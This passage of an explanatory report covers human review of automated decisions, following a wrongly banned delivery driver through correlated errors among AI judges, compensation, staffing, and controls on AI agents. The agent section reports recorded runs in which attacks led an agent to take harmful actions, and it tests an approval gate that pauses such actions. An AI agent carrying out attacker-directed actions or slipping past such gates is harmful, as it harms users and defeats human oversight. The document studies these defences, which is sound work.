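The way software presents its advice can help people catch its mistakes. Evaluative designs generally set out evidence for and against the options instead of defending one answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied people using AI to decide which law a piece of online content might break. When the AI was wrong, people who used an evaluative design were 28 percentage points more likely to choose the right law than those who used a conventional system with explanations.

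Software can also save reviewers time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking whether creditors had met the legal requirements for a judgment against someone who never answered the lawsuit. The tool improved reviewers' accuracy by 6% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter.

Working conditions also affect how reviewers decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding the software doesn't harm their careers when managers measure how many cases they close. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that organisations should assess the reviewers' competence and performance as well as the software's. The platform shouldn't set a target for reversals, though, because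 reviewers could meet it by reopening accounts at random.

The driver's reviewer works outside the fraud team and sees neither score at first. He starts with the three refunds and searches the platform's records for the same building. In the 11 months since the platform banned her, nine more parcels have gone missing there, with four different drivers. He reopens her account, which the old file alone would probably not have persuaded him to do.

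### Whether a second model helps

Having another AI model do the reviewing would be much cheaper, but this works well only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven developers. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, together they are worth about

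*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent models. The average correlation on the main set of questions was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. By the same formula, adding a second model to the first brings the total to about 1.4.

Agreement between the models was therefore less reassuring than it looked. On the main set, all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The best single model did about as well as, or better than, the whole panel.

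These were language puzzles, and several of the models are now old, but later studies also found shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, instruction style or random seed did not remove the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. A model from another developer is still a better choice than a second one from the same developer, because Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share more errors.

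An AI reviewer may be more useful if it has to look something up. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI-written drafts, some of which contained a wrong figure. Almost every review checked either nothing or everything. The model corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. On the driver's platform, a second model would probably add more by searching for later thefts in the building than by rereading the original file. A person should still decide whether to keep the ban.

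### Putting the result right

Reopening the account repairs only part of the damage. The platform also deletes the flag from the shared database and asks the database's operator which companies have read it. The operator's search log lists the bank, the insurer and the phone company. The platform tells each of them that the flag was wrong and asks them to reconsider any decision that relied on it.

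Those companies can act on the message only if they kept records too. If the bank noted that it refused the driver because of the flag, it can invite her to apply again, but if it stored only "refused", it may not know whether the flag affected the decision.

Compensation should cover losses that can't be undone. If the driver lost £250 a month, the platform owes her £2,750 for the 11 months, and the insurer can refund the extra premium. A standard rate based on each driver's earlier earnings would spare everyone from proving what they would have earned, which the landlord with the mistaken Virgin Money marker could not do, though it would overpay some drivers who found other work. British law gives people a right to compensation if a breach of data protection rules harms them, according to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), but a mistaken decision may not breach those rules. The platform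 should therefore promise compensation in its own terms.

The reviewer's discovery may also help other drivers. The platform can search for drivers it banned over parcels from the same building, and for other buildings where thefts continued after a ban.

### Staffing for 100,000 decisions a year

Suppose the platform makes 100,000 decisions a year about whether to keep an account open, and its software proposes to close 4,000. The check during the provisional period clears 1,000 of those drivers. The other 3,000 bans lapse after three years, with reviews after one year and two. Once the system has been running for a few years, the annual work is at most this:

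| Task | Cases | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before closing an account | 4,000 | 45 minutes | 3,000 |
| Scheduled reviews | 6,000 | 30 minutes | 3,000 |
| Drivers' challenges | 300 | 1 hour | 300 |
| Changed results after two model updates | 1,200 | 30 minutes | 600 |
| Random sample | 400 | 2 hours | 800 |
| Corrections and compensation | 2,000 | 30 minutes | 1,000 |
| Total | | | 8,700 |

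Five full-time reviewers, each working 1,800 hours a year, could do this. If each costs £40,000 a year, the platform pays £200,000, or £2 per decision, plus the cost of the software. An unnecessary ban costs a driver £3,000 a year in the earlier example, so the reviews are worth the money if they let 67 drivers return a year sooner.

The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on how many decisions go against people. If the software proposed 20,000 closures instead of 4,000 and everything except the random sample grew in proportion, the platform would need about 22 reviewers.

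A newly discovered fault can also overwhelm a small team. If it affected 2,000 closed accounts, five reviewers working on nothing else would need almost six weeks to check them all. The platform could provisionally let most of those drivers back to deliver only low-value parcels while the reviewers check their accounts.

### Comparison with existing frameworks

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) credits Alfrink and colleagues (2022) with the most systematic account of how to make AI systems easier to challenge. Their framework runs from the first business plan to monitoring after launch, and combines five features of the system with six practices for its developers. British organisations can also use *Human review*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection.

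| Part of the design | Alfrink and colleagues | ICO |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Inputs, rules and state of the model | Log of reviewers' decisions and reasons |
| Provisional period | A second system can send disputed decisions to a person first | Manual checks if accuracy falls too low |
| Triggers | Mainly a challenge by the person or someone acting for them | Regular assessment of where human review is most useful |
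| Re-run on a new model | Decisions should be reproducible | None |
| Random sample | Monitoring after launch | Documented sampling method and size |
| Reviewer | Authority and ability to change the decision | Independence, training and a manageable caseload |
| Remedy | New decision, reversal or compensation | A process for overturning decisions |

The main difference is who notices a problem. Alfrink and colleagues concentrate on helping people challenge decisions, individually or as a group, and their framework does more than the seven-part design to involve those people before launch. But neither their framework nor the guidance sets a date for reviewing unchallenged decisions, or has the deployer search old cases after correcting a model.

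The British guidance recommends having a way to re-examine the work of a "rogue" reviewer. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* praises the 2022 framework but calls for more attention to organisational culture. Staff may see a fault and say nothing because objecting is unwelcome. The paper also argues that the operator, not the person affected, should have the burden of proof when a decision's fairness is disputed. In a scheduled review, the ban would therefore end unless the platform could still justify it.

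### AI agents that act directly

An AI agent can carry out a decision as well as make it. It might close the driver's account, message her and file the fraud flag within seconds, which leaves no natural pause for a check. The deployer has to add that pause, and its three main tools are undo, staged execution and confirmation before irreversible steps.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own working memory, which software can always rewind, from the changes it has made in the world. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort those changes into five classes, from R0 for actions that only read data to R4 for effects such as disclosing information to outsiders. An agent's action counts as exactly reversible only if

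- someone has saved the earlier state in full;
- the agent or its user can restore that state without anyone else's help; and
- no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

Closing the driver's account could meet all three conditions. Filing the fraud flag fails the third as soon as a bank reads it, even if the platform could delete the entry from the database.

Undoing an action can cause further damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change it, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit, which removed both changes. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs, and did not undo the edit when they overlapped. In a database, undoing the creation of a table erased a row that someone had added later, even though the database then looked the same as it had at the start. Restoring the driver's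 account from a copy made in March 2024 could likewise erase a new address or a payment she had received since then.

Staged execution divides a task into steps that the system can cancel before going further. *POLAR* (2026) describes two examples. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS saves a checkpoint before each group of steps and logs its actions so that a separate agent can reverse them. *POLAR* objects that people can inspect how the system reverses its steps only after it has done so. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's memory and environment together, and keeps a note of the failed attempt to inform the next one.

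These methods work best inside systems the deployer controls. *Always-On Agents* found that rollback was the rarest capability in its survey, and that undoing effects outside the system, such as payments, was even rarer.

For those effects, the agent should ask for approval first. Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that pauses an agent before risky actions, using 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of those runs, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. Their gate would have paused all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. It would have caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the gate would have paused the agent for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

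The replay can't show whether the person asked for approval would have made the right choice. At the same rate of about 1.6 requests per task, an agent handling 100,000 decisions a year would ask for approval more than 157,000 times, and staff would soon approve requests without reading them. The platform could let the agent prepare the closure, the message and the flag together, then ask for approval once, with the evidence attached, before anything leaves the platform's systems.

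The classes are also open to dispute. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more cautious. A deployer should treat an action as irreversible until tests show that it can be undone.

### Keeping records and minimising data

A week of a driver's phone locations reveals where she lives and whom she visits. The GDPR requires companies to collect and keep no more personal data than they need, so a privacy regulator could object to storing those locations for years in case of a review. A large store of old decisions also attracts thieves, and the platform might be tempted to use the data for other purposes.

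Without a record, however, the driver may be unable to show that the decision was wrong. The platform needs full records only for the decisions that went against someone, which limits the conflict. It can promptly delete the inputs behind the 96,000 decisions to leave an account open. For the rest, it can save only what the model used, replace customers' names with codes, and keep the records separate from its training and marketing data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for system logs would be too short for a yearly review.

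The record and the ban should end together. If the platform has to delete its evidence after three years, it can no longer defend the ban and should lift it. This rule could encourage the platform to keep data longer to prolong its bans, so the platform should first decide how long a ban is justified and then set the storage period to match.

### Small deployers

One person can re-examine rejections at a letting agent that gets 200 applications a year and can't hire five reviewers. If the agent's software rejects 20 applicants, that person could check every rejection in 20 hours a year and keep the records in a spreadsheet.

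Small deployers have more trouble with the technical parts, because they can't retrain a model or run an old version, and 20 cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The software's developer can re-run past decisions for all its customers when it corrects a fault, send each customer a list of affected people, and pool random samples from many agents to estimate the error rate. Agents would need to insist on this in their contracts, but one small customer has little bargaining power, so a law requiring it of developers would be more reliable.

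### Promises made under an old model

Suppose the platform tells a banned driver that it will take him back if he works for another courier for three months and photographs every delivery. He does so, but by then the platform uses a new model that doesn't take photographs into account and still scores him above the ban threshold. The platform should keep its promise, because he has spent three months relying on it.

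Re-running old decisions should lead to reviews of refusals, bans and flags, but leave benefits already granted in place unless the person lied or a separate rule allows a review. A lender that re-runs its approved loans through a new model will find some borrowers whom that model would have refused, but it shouldn't demand the money back from those who are paying on time.

Keeping an old promise can become dangerous, for instance if a new model detects that an approved driver has been attacking customers. The platform can then open a new case on that evidence. It can also limit the problem by making its offers expire after a set period, such as six months.

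### Gaming

A thief who knows the review date could wait for it, though most would find it quicker to open a new account under another name. The platform can limit what the patient ones steal by giving reinstated drivers only low-value parcels at first. Banned drivers might also send forged evidence or repeat the same request every week, so the platform can give more weight to its own records and refuse a repeated request unless it contains something new. It can tell a driver which refunds counted against her without publishing the threshold.

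The deployer has more opportunities to cheat than the driver. It could leave embarrassing cases out of the random sample, renew every ban with a standard paragraph, or call its model updates "maintenance" so they never trigger a re-run. An outside auditor can make this harder by choosing the sample from a complete list of case numbers and planting a few test cases among the scheduled reviews.
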